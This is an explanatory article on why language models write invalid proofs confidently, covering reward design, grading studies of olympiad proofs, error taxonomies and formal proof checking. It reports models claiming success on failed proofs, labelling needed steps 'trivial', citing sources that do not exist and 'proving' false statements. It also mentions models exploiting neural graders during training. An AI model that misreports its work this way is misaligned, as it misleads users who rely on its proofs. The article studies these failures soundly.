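# Invalid mathematical proofs written confidently by language models: the errors, how they are found, and what proof assistants can check

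## What counts as a proof, and how a language model comes to write one

A mathematical proof is an argument from accepted starting points to a conclusion, in which each step follows from what came before. A language model is a program trained to continue text. Asked to prove a theorem, it will usually write something that reads like a proof, in the mix of prose and symbols that textbooks use. Some of these proofs are correct, including some hard ones. Others rely on an invalid step or an unjustified claim, but are written just as confidently.

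Both kinds can come from the same system. NVIDIA researchers entered a system in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school pupils, and it produced six proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that official graders gave four proofs full marks and the other two one point each out of seven. The total, 30 out of 42, was enough for a gold medal.

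### What a proof has to do

Mathematicians agree about proofs to a degree that is rare in other fields. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, attribute this to the fact that anyone who doubts an argument can, in principle, insist that its author spell it out until each step is a direct application of the axioms and the rules of logic. Their example is Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. The claim was very far from what most mathematicians believed, but nobody had to appeal to authority to settle it. Critics pointed out a subtle flaw, and Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim.

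Published proofs contain far less detail than that, so philosophers have tried to say what an ordinary proof must provide. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss several candidates. A proof is surveyable if one person can grasp and verify it as a whole. It is transferable if a relevant expert becomes convinced from the steps alone. It is fixable if experts could easily correct its errors without substantial new mathematics. Accepted mathematics does not always meet these standards. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, no single person can survey it, and the mathematicians involved believe that it contains many errors, all of them small. Transferability is probably the standard to keep for a language model's proofs, because there is no author whose reputation could make up for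 a missing step.

Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many primes illustrates two ways a proof can go wrong. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together, add 1, and call the result N. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so every prime factor of N is missing from the list, and no finite list can contain all the primes. This argument assumes that N has a prime factor. A claim that an argument needs but does not prove is an unjustified step, though few graders would object to this one because it is true and standard. If the writer instead concluded that N is itself prime, the proof would be invalid, meaning that some step does not follow, whether or not the theorem is true. N is not always prime (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509), but the proof can be repaired in one line by concluding only that N has a prime factor missing from the list.

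Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, describes how the chatbots of about 2023 tried to prove a harder relative of this theorem, that infinitely many primes end in 7. They adapted Euclid's proof by multiplying together some primes that end in 7, multiplying by 10, adding 7, and asserting that the result must have a prime factor ending in 7. The theorem is true, but the assertion is false, since starting from the single prime 17 gives 177, which is 3 × 59. No small repair will fix the proof, because the whole argument depends on that assertion.

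It is easy to run the following situations together:

- The theorem is false. Buzzard's example is a request to prove that infinitely many even numbers end in 7. No even number does, so every purported proof must contain an error somewhere.
- The theorem is true but the proof is invalid, as with the primes ending in 7.
- The proof is valid but omits a step that an informed reader can supply, as with Euclid's prime factor.
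- The final answer is correct but the reasoning is not. Cancelling the two 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right, by a rule that is nonsense.

Telling a harmless omission from a missing proof takes judgement. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an expert grading of model solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that OpenAI's o3-mini frequently skipped essential steps by labelling them "trivial", a word careful authors use for steps that really are routine. Automatic graders can misjudge gaps too. The grading model developed in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) often treated a false universal claim as "missing justification" and gave partial credit to an argument whose entire method had failed.

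Researchers usually measure mathematical ability with final-answer benchmarks, which compare the number or expression at the end of a model's output with the known answer, typically using a simple program. These benchmarks ignore the reasoning, so a high score doesn't show that a model's proofs are valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took problems from such a benchmark, kept only the model solutions with a correct final answer, and had judges with olympiad experience read the reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the judges also required a valid proof, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. The loss was far larger on the problems in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), where xAI's Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% to 6.0% when the steps also had to be sound. These models date from 2025, and *Stress-Testing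 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models.

### Informal and formal proof

The examples above are informal proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. A formal proof is written in a precise logical language, with every inference explicit enough for a program to check. This requires much more detail, as Buzzard illustrates with the identity (x + y)³ = x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² + y³. A school pupil can multiply it out in a few lines, but a proof from the axioms alone is surprisingly long, because just putting the eight terms in the right order means using the rules a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) many times.

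Isabelle and Lean are proof assistants, programs in which people, and now language models, write definitions, theorems and formal proofs. A small core called the kernel checks whether each inference is allowed, while helper programs called tactics fill in tedious steps such as the rearrangement above. Klowden and Tao estimate that, even with tactics, turning an informal proof into a formal one takes five to ten times as long as writing the informal proof.

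Philosophers disagree about how informal proofs relate to formal ones. On the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if and only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, reject this as an account of what makes proofs valuable. They argue that logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so formal correctness tracks mathematical correctness and not the other way round. But they grant that something is odd if a proof resists formalization, which is most of the agreement needed for catching bad proofs.

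Weatherall and Wolfson report a qualification from Jeremy Avigad, a prominent defender of the Standard View, who thinks that producing the formal proof may involve filling gaps and correcting errors in the informal proof. If so, a successful formal proof can establish the theorem without showing that the informal proof was valid as written.

### How training shapes the proofs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it, and repeats. In pretraining, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous collection of human writing, including proofs. This training favours text that resembles a proof, but it does not check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The classic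 proof that √2 is irrational appeared many times in the training text of early models, and the variations for other square roots appeared less often. Tanswell and Berg recall that these models consistently reproduced the √2 proof but often failed on √3, √8 or √23, each of which needs some further mathematical input.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed account. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A rule-based program looked for the final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and compared it with the known answer; a further reward went to correct formatting. Each attempt then received an "advantage",

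A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation run over all 16 rewards. Training pushed up the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and pushed down the rest.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer. Without the formatting reward, each attempt's reward is 1 or 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The steps don't affect the advantage, so a right answer that came from two mistakes that cancelled still gets +1.73, while an attempt that was sound until a slip in the last line gets −0.58. An attempt that stops without an answer also gets −0.58, so guessing can raise its advantage but can't lower it.

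DeepSeek deliberately used a reward that placed no constraint on the reasoning, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using a second neural network as judge, because in large-scale training models tend to find ways to exploit such judges. The method raised the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But many theorems have no final answer to compare, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), also at DeepSeek, observed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way still frequently wrote invalid proofs.

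Their remedy was to reward the proof itself. They trained a language model as a grader to list the defects in a proof and then score it: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with fatal errors or critical gaps. That score became the reward for the model that writes proofs. Moshkov and colleagues largely followed this design for their olympiad system, and *QED-Nano* (2026) used graded proofs as the reward for a small model. Rewarding only the final answer remains the usual method, however. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (October 2026) describes mathematical reasoning as still largely trained on problems with a checkable answer.

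### Fluent style and the single bad step

Before language models, the style of a proof helped readers judge whether it was correct. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell test" that experienced mathematicians use to judge how convincing an argument is, well before they have checked its steps. It worked tolerably well because people with poor mathematical intuition tended to write proofs with visible surface problems. This doesn't hold for language models, which are trained to produce text that looks like a correct proof. Their proofs can be flawless in style and still contain a blunder such as the assertion that all odd numbers are prime.

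Tanswell and Berg point out that some studies of refereeing suggest mathematicians check the overall idea of a proof and do not always read it line by line. Written proofs also contain many routine passages where no competent mathematician would make an error, but a language model might. The reader therefore loses both the usual warning signs and the usual sense of where to expect errors. Tanswell and Berg also call the output of language models indifferent to truth. That seems fair for pretraining but less fair after reinforcement learning, where getting the answer right changes what the model is likely to write. Still, rewarding correct final answers does not make weak steps in a proof easier to recognize.

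A single mistake can invalidate a whole proof. Buzzard contrasts a multiple-choice exam, where a false statement might lose a mark, with a purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where one false assertion invalidates the whole argument. Later steps rely on earlier ones, so if step 12 is wrong, every step that depends on it is unsupported, however carefully it was derived. Longer proofs are also at greater risk. If each of 100 steps had an independent 0.99 probability of being correct, the chance that all 100 were correct would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

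Klowden and Tao note that a single misplaced sign can invalidate a lengthy argument, but that a proof with a clear strategy is more likely to survive local errors. A reader therefore needs to find the first error, the earliest step at which the argument becomes unreliable, and then work out how much of the argument depends on it.

### Checking a proof, and the evidence that checks provide

A human expert grades an informal proof by reading it with the problem and sometimes a reference solution. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their 13 judges the problem, the proof and any available reference solution, but hid which model had written the proof. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, from which the researchers estimate that each judge errs about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error.

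A model grader reads the same kind of text, usually with written marking criteria, and gives a score. It is practical to run one many times on every proof, but several model graders can miss the same flaw. At the 2026 olympiad, the graders inside the NVIDIA system and a separate panel of models that Moshkov and colleagues ran afterwards both put the system's total at roughly 32 points. The official total was 30. The whole difference came from the two proofs that the human graders had given one point each.

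A proof assistant accepts only formal statements and formal proofs, so someone must first translate a proof written in prose. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) defines autoformalization as automatically translating into a formal language while preserving meaning, according to some criterion of equivalence. The paper distinguishes that criterion from the computable test used in its place in practice, because informal language is ambiguous and sameness of meaning is hard to define.

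Expert grading can show how often a model's proofs are invalid on a given set of problems. It is expensive, and the problems come mostly from competitions. About 84% of those in the Open Proof Corpus are at high-school level.

In controlled tests, experimenters ask models to prove statements they already know are false, so they can tell that any resulting proof is wrong without finding the error in it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a finding from one such benchmark, BrokenMath, that the strongest model tested still returned "proofs" about 29% of the time. However, a deliberately corrupted theorem may not resemble anything a mathematician would seriously ask a model to prove.

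In the First Proof project, mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research whose answers had never appeared publicly. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports that the best systems tested failed on nearly all of them, and that they produced long, well-typeset, wrong proofs where a person might have said "I don't know". Ten questions are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they show what errors look like on research questions rather than contest problems.

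Formal checking is the most reliable way to verify a proof, but it verifies only the formal text. Because of this reliability, *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) asks mathematicians who report results from language models to supply a formalization. It also warns that the formal definitions may not match the informal ones, and that language models have found bugs in proof checkers that let defective proofs through.

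## Competition proofs graded by human experts

Mathematical olympiads are a convenient test of whether a model can write a valid proof. The problems are new on the day of the contest, so a model trained earlier cannot have seen their solutions. Each problem also has a proof that a talented school pupil can find and write within a few hours.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

*Proof or Bluff?*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose six problems all require proofs. Each model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 264 attempts. The prompt stated that human judges would grade the proofs, that stating the result would not be enough, and that leaving out important steps would lower the grade.

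The four graders had each either belonged to a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. For each problem, two of them independently graded every attempt on the usual seven-point olympiad scale, with partial credit for real progress. The USAMO does not publish official solutions or marking schemes, so the judges took solutions from online olympiad forums, checked them, and wrote their own schemes. Problem 1, for instance, was to prove that for every large enough odd n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than a given number d. Solutions could earn one point for a formula for the digits, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound itself, and one for choosing a large enough threshold and finishing the proof.

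The table gives average scores over the four attempts, with separate columns for the two easiest problems.

| Model | Grading round | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | later | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | later | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | later | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | later | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | first | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
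| Grok 3 | later | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | first | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | first | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | first | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | first | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | first | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The first version of the paper covered fewer models and reported that all of them scored below 5%, or about two points out of 42. The latest version includes five models added after the initial grading. Four of these did clearly better, and the best scored 30%. In the first round of grading, the judges could not see which model had written each proof, but they were not fully blinded in the later round.

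Even the better scores came from very few problems. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 earned full marks on Problem 1 in all four attempts and most of the marks on Problem 4, but almost nothing on the other four problems. Only one of the seven weaker models' 168 attempts earned full marks, by Grok 3 on Problem 1. A statistical test separates the top four models from the rest, though with some doubt about o4-mini and Grok 3. Six problems are too few to rank the models within either group.

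### Where the proofs first went wrong

For each failed proof the judges recorded the first error, counting inadequately explained reasoning as an error, and put it into one of four classes:

- Logic: a fallacy or an unjustified leap. On Problem 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that a certain quantity must be zero for one index, and then claimed the same for every index by "continuing this logic".
- Assumption: an unproven or false premise that undermines later steps. On Problem 4, which is about geometry, o3-mini silently assumed that one of the points lies outside a certain circle, and the assumption was wrong.
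- Creativity: a strategy that could not have worked. Problem 3 describes a game, and o3-mini and most other models tried to prove that Bob wins it, although Alice has a winning strategy.
- Algebra or arithmetic: a critical miscalculation, such as the one that the original DeepSeek-R1 made on Problem 5.

Problem 5 asks for which positive integers k the expression

(1/(n+1)) · Σ C(n,i)^k, summed over i = 0, …, n,

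is a whole number for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is a binomial coefficient. The correct answer is every even k. DeepSeek-R1 tested k = 4 with n = 7, where the coefficients are 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1. It gave the sum of their fourth powers as 1,894,391, found that 8 does not divide this, and ruled out k = 4. The true sum is 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377. The coefficients come in equal pairs, so the sum has to be even, and an odd total was wrong on sight.

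Logic errors were the most common type of error. Most of the models calculated well and handled long symbolic manipulations without any software. The original DeepSeek-R1 made notably more algebra and arithmetic errors than the others, but its May version made no critical ones.

The classes overlap somewhat. The same sentence can count as a leap without justification or as an unproven assumption. "Creativity" describes a plan while the other classes describe steps, so an error can fit both kinds of class, since any purported proof that Bob wins must also contain a false step. The evidence that justification was the weak point seems solid, but I wouldn't rely on the exact share of errors in each class.

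The judges also noted two habits that appeared across the classes of error. Models called needed steps "trivial", despite the warning in the prompt, and they proved a special case but claimed to have proved the general one. Problem 2 concerns a polynomial P in which every real factor of a certain degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero, and asks for a proof that P has a nonreal root. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking supposed that all the roots were real and then chose them to be 1, 2, …, n. The factor (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) has no zero coefficients, because all its roots are positive, and the model declared a contradiction. But P is given, so the solver cannot choose its roots. If they include 1 and −1, then (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1 is a factor with no x term, so the general case needs a further argument. Models may generalize from examples so often because they were trained on problems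 with numerical answers, where spotting a pattern in a few cases is a reasonable way to find the answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently cited sources that do not exist, especially on problems it could not solve. In Problem 6, n people share cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each person can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, each group worth at least 1 to that person. The solver must prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone receives cupcakes worth at least 1 to them. All four of Gemini's attempts cited works that the judges could not find. One relied on a "Fair Partition Lemma", supposedly from a paper with an emoji in its title. The lemma is the problem without the condition that the groups consist of neighbouring cupcakes, so the model assumed something stronger than what it had to prove.

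Another failure seems to come directly from training on final answers. Problem 5 required a proof as well as an answer. QwQ-32B correctly concluded that the answer is all even numbers, but then reasoned that the answer had to go in a box and that a boxed answer should be a single integer, so it boxed the number 2.

Almost every failed attempt included a claim to have solved the problem. Two of the three models tested as graders gave the proofs far too many points.

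### The Open Proof Corpus

Six problems are too few to show how models perform across olympiad mathematics. The Open Proof Corpus (Dekoninck et al.), from many of the same researchers, contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, written by six models. Over four weeks, 13 judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect, following guidelines on how many small mistakes and omissions a correct proof could contain. They could decline a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the proofs.

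After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also received a list of possible gaps generated by o4-mini, without a verdict. They reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Because the lists could also have biased the judges towards o4-mini's verdicts, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with the model before and after the change. They found no significant difference.

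The judges accepted 43% of the proofs. This figure depends heavily on the choice of problems, because the researchers aimed for a success rate of roughly 50% to get a useful mixture of valid and invalid proofs. When models solved about 65% of national contest problems, the researchers added more international ones. o4-mini solved almost 20% of the problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the olympiad's problems are chosen. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of 114 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, although for these the prompt included the final answer whenever the problem had one. Many of the corpus's problems were public before the models were trained. A small experiment suggested that this mattered less than problem difficulty, but the researchers could not rule out some effect.

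The estimate of the judges' own error rate, mentioned earlier, comes from the roughly 10% of proofs that two of them graded. Suppose each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement of 90.4% gives

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

and p is about 5%. Later work has adopted the agreement figure as a standard: *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses it as the normal rate for competitions with correct-or-incorrect grading.

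The formula assumes that judges are equally likely to wrongly accept a proof and to wrongly reject one, but most disagreements came from overlooked errors. Suppose that judges made no other kind of mistake, and let q be the chance that a judge overlooks the error in an invalid proof. Judges rejected 57% of the proofs, so a disagreement rate of 9.6% means 2 × 0.57 × q = 0.096, and q is about 8%. The true share of correct proofs would then be about 38%, not 43%. It could be even lower, because an error subtle enough for both judges to miss produces no disagreement.

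The gap between right answers and valid proofs described earlier was measured on 112 of the corpus's problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 found the right answer about equally often on these, but o3's score fell far more than Gemini's when the proof also had to be correct. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, which a comparison of final answers would not have shown.

### Olympiad results since then

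The strongest models have improved greatly since these studies. MathArena, which began as a collection of recent competition problems, now tests models on new contests as they appear, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports its results as of May 2026. On USAMO 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, or about 41 and 40 points out of 42. Other models scored much lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro at 60.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%. How far to trust an olympiad proof therefore still depended heavily on which model wrote it.

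The size of the improvement depends on which earlier score is used as the starting point. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares these scores with a best score of just under 5% for models released before USAMO 2025. The latest version of *Proof or Bluff?* counts Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models available by then, which would put the starting point at about 25%. Either way, most of the rise happened within about a year.

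Two people graded each proof in 2025, but in 2026 a panel of three models proposed the marks and people then reviewed every solution. The reviewers changed very few marks, which suggests that the panel was accurate, though seeing a proposed mark may also have inclined them to keep it. The reviewers found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, while Qwen3.5-397B's were often too short and left out important details.

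Official juries provide a more independent check. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam competition let the MathArena researchers submit six sets of solutions, and the official jury graded them. The jury knew that models had written the solutions. A DeepSeek model, running in the DeepSeekMath-V2 system, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

In 2025, the IMO coordinated officially with some AI developers for the first time, and its judges certified those companies' results, according to The Express Tribune. Google DeepMind was one of them, and the IMO's coordinators graded its model's proofs by the same criteria as the students' (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Independent quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming that the model scored 35 out of 42.

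OpenAI announced the same score but had not officially entered. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces the company's statement, in which its researcher Alexander Wei said that OpenAI had run its own evaluation under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Both companies' systems were experimental, and each solved five of the six problems. The models MathArena tested on the same problems that year scored below 40%.

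The 2026 results are harder to sort. Official graders gave NVIDIA 30 points. In July, AFP reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, had each claimed a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and had allowed no human intervention. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported Xiaohongshu's score as fact, but AFP attributed both scores to the companies and quoted nobody from the IMO. AFP also described a private test by the investor Deedy Das, who said four leading models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, had each scored 42 on the same problems.

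Xiaohongshu's claim is the strongest of these, because the organisers could contradict it. The choice of grader matters, since NVIDIA's model graders gave higher marks than the official graders did. Companies can also withhold poor results, so the scores they announce will tend to be the good ones. Still, the results on USAMO 2026 make perfect scores believable, and the best systems can probably now write valid proofs for most olympiad problems.

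### From olympiads to research

Olympiad problems are known to have fairly short solutions, because the organisers solve them before setting them. But a mathematician asking about a new conjecture may not know whether it is true. MathArena tests this case by altering claims from recent research papers so that they are false, then asking models to prove them. A model passes if it either identifies the statement as false or reports that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on USAMO 2026 but passed only 37.7% of these tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 16.2%. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7%, but still produced supposed proofs of more than a quarter of the false statements.

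Research proofs also rely on a large literature, so unfamiliar lemmas are normal, and an invented one may be hard to distinguish from a real result in a neighbouring field. An olympiad solution needs only a few standard theorems, so an unfamiliar lemma stands out. Olympiads also give partial credit. Six points out of seven is an excellent score, but a research proof with a step that nobody can prove does not establish a theorem.

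Olympiad judges grade with a known solution and a marking scheme, but the referee of a new result often has neither. First Proof tests models on questions from mathematicians' own research. For its second round, the organisers paid experts to grade the proofs and brought them to Harvard for two days of intensive review. Scientific American noted that reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, and quoted Williams, one of the organisers, calling the grading of AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". The results appeared in June 2026. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

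## Kinds of error, step by step

The olympiad graders' four classes are too broad to show which kind of step fails, and their six problems came from a single contest. Other researchers have sorted errors into narrower classes, using problems that range from school geometry to doctoral examinations. In most of these studies, missing justification is among the most common errors. But the researchers define their classes so differently that percentages are hard to compare across studies.

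### Ten classes of failed proof

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 problems: 52 at junior high school level, 88 at senior high school level and 60 at undergraduate level. They avoided famous contest problems and favoured reworked exam questions, which were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Some of the problems are textbook facts, such as the theorem that a tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact. Each of ten models wrote one proof per problem. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each proof by marking ten classes of error as present or absent. A proof counted as correct only if it contained no errors.

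The main classes are:

- Transformation error: proving a different statement, usually a weaker one. Showing that the terms of a series tend to zero does not show that the series converges. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … tend to zero, but the sum grows without limit.
- Over-generalization: concluding that something always holds because it holds in a few cases. The number n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 1 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41².
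- Circular reasoning: using the conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third by appealing to the fact that a straight line is the shortest path. In most axiom systems for geometry, that fact itself rests on the theorem about triangles.
- Logic violation: a step that breaks a rule of logic or algebra, such as subtracting one inequality from another.
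- Hidden assumption: using a theorem or an operation without establishing its conditions. An example is differentiating a function known only to be continuous. The absolute value of x is continuous everywhere but has no derivative at 0.
- Vague argument: relying on a picture, on intuition or on the word "obvious".
- Incomplete proof: leaving out a whole component, such as one direction of an "if and only if" or the inductive step of an induction.

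Three rarer kinds of error are impossible constructions, neglected endpoints, and proofs by cases that leave out a case. OpenAI's o4-mini left out a case in its proof that an angle at the circumference of a circle is half the corresponding angle at the centre. It added two smaller angles, which is right only if the centre lies inside the angle at the circumference. Otherwise the proof has to subtract one from the other.

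Every model's failures fell mainly into four classes: logic violations, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. On harder problems the share of hidden assumptions fell slightly, while the other three became more common.

A proof with a hidden assumption can still reach the correct result. The original DeepSeek-R1 had to show that a certain sum over the roots of cos x = sx tends to 2/π² as s shrinks to zero. It replaced each root with its limiting value, added up the resulting infinite series and got 2/π². But the number of roots grows as s shrinks, so taking the limit term by term needs a justification, and the model gave none. The step is valid because, for small s, the kth term stays below a fixed constant divided by k².

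Gemini 2.5 Pro made a hidden assumption when asked to prove that eˣ ln x + 2eˣ⁻¹/x is greater than 1 for every positive x. It tried to derive a contradiction, which required a certain function to be decreasing, but it never proved that the function was. It then wrote that its own argument was flawed, added "I am stuck in this loop", and still presented the inequality as its final answer. The inequality has a short proof. Multiplying both sides by x/eˣ gives x ln x > xe⁻ˣ − 2/e. The left side has a minimum of −1/e at x = 1/e, and the right side has a maximum of −1/e at x = 1. Because these points are different, the left side is always greater.

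The later of two Gemini 2.5 Pro previews had the highest accuracy, 59.5%, while the original DeepSeek-R1 and o1 both scored 14.0%. Eight of the ten models scored below 60% even on the easiest problems. These figures depend heavily on the grader. OpenAI's o3 scored 32.5% when Gemini graded its proofs, 46.5% when the May version of DeepSeek-R1 did, and 63.5% when ByteDance's Doubao-1.6 did. The ranking of the models stayed much the same across graders.

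Guo and colleagues relied on Gemini because its verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders. The Matthews correlation between them was 0.876 on 240 proofs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gemini's mistakes were usually too strict. For example, it rejected a sound proof of the divisibility test for 11 because the problem had listed rules for adding and subtracting remainders but not for multiplying them.

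The human graders only marked proofs as right or wrong, so nobody checked the ten classes in the same way, and some of the published examples suggest that the labels are less reliable than the verdicts. In one, f and g are continuous functions from the interval [0, 1] to itself, f is increasing, and the task is to prove that

∫ f(g(x)) dx ≤ ∫ f(x) dx + ∫ g(x) dx.

DeepSeek-R1's proof treats each x separately, with one case for g(x) ≤ x and another for g(x) > x. This division is valid because the two cases cover every possibility for any single x. The published explanation calls it faulty because g may exceed x in some places and not in others. The actual error is a few lines later, in the claim that f(x) + g(x) is at least 1, which is false whenever both values are small.

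Another example is labelled "logic violation". Given integers x₁ and x₂ with x₁ < x₂ < −b/2, DeepSeek-R1 concluded that x₁ + x₂ < −b − 1. The published counterexample sets both integers to 3, which violates the condition x₁ < x₂. The claim is true, since x₁ ≤ x₂ − 1 and so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₂ − 1 < −b − 1. At worst, the model justified a true step badly. The four dominant classes are probably right as a broad pattern, but the labels in this data do not reliably distinguish false steps from true steps that are badly justified.

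### Right answers to inequality problems

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* covers only inequalities, which allowed its researchers to test for specific recurring errors. IMO-level medallists wrote 200 new problems for it. The answer to each problem is either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so a program can check it.

One of the training problems illustrates how a solver can get the answer without a proof. It asks for the largest C such that

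√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real a, b and c. Setting all three variables to 1/2 makes each square root equal to √(1/2), so the sum is 3√2/2, or about 2.12. That is the correct answer. But the substitution only shows that C cannot be any larger. Some other choice of a, b and c might make the sum smaller, and ruling that out takes a general argument, in this case Minkowski's inequality.

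Four model graders each searched the solutions for one kind of flaw. The toy-case check flags general conclusions drawn from particular values. The logical-gap check flags skipped transitions and unsupported claims. The approximation check flags decimals used in place of exact values. Writing 1.414 for √2 is harmless in a side remark, but it breaks a step that needs x² ≥ 2, because 1.414² is 1.999396. The calculation check converts the solutions' numerical expressions into Python code and runs it.

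The table gives the average failure rate on each check for the models in the original comparison, and how often each grader agreed with human labels on a development set. A solution can fail several checks. The last column comes from the public IneqMath leaderboard, which lists later results.

| Check | Average failure rate | Agreement with human labels | Failure rate of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
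| Logical gap | 85.0% | 96% | 31.0% |
| Toy case | 59.7% | 91% | 4.5% |
| Approximation | 26.9% | 96% | 6.5% |
| Calculation | 6.8% | 71% | 2.0% |

On average, the models in the original comparison answered 43.0% of the problems correctly, but only 5.0% of their solutions had the right answer and passed all four step checks. The calculation rates are the least reliable, given how often that grader disagreed with people.

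A 10,000-token limit on the output of reasoning models also distorts the original averages. Under that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7.0% of the answers right. It never failed the approximation check, probably because an unfinished solution contains few steps to object to. With 30,000 tokens, it got 68.0% of the answers right, and 43.5% of its solutions passed every check. A higher limit did not help o1, which passed every check on 8.0% of problems with 10,000 tokens and 7.5% with 40,000.

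GPT-5, from August 2025, leads the leaderboard, with 66.5% of answers right and 47.0% of solutions fully correct. It almost never presented special cases as general proofs, but nearly a third of its solutions still had a logical gap. xAI's Grok 4 got more answers right, 76.0%, but only 8.0% of its solutions were fully correct, because 86.0% had a logical gap. Writing style may explain part of this, since a model that writes tersely will fail the gap check more often, whether or not it could supply the missing steps.

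### Slips in elementary algebra

The calculation check tests only arithmetic on specific numbers. It misses a wrongly expanded bracket, which contains no numbers to run through Python, so the 6.8% above does not measure the rate of algebra errors. Guo and colleagues count algebra errors as logic violations, along with every other kind of faulty deduction. Neither study gives a separate rate for algebra errors.

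They are worth separating anyway, because a reader can expose most of them in seconds by substituting numbers:

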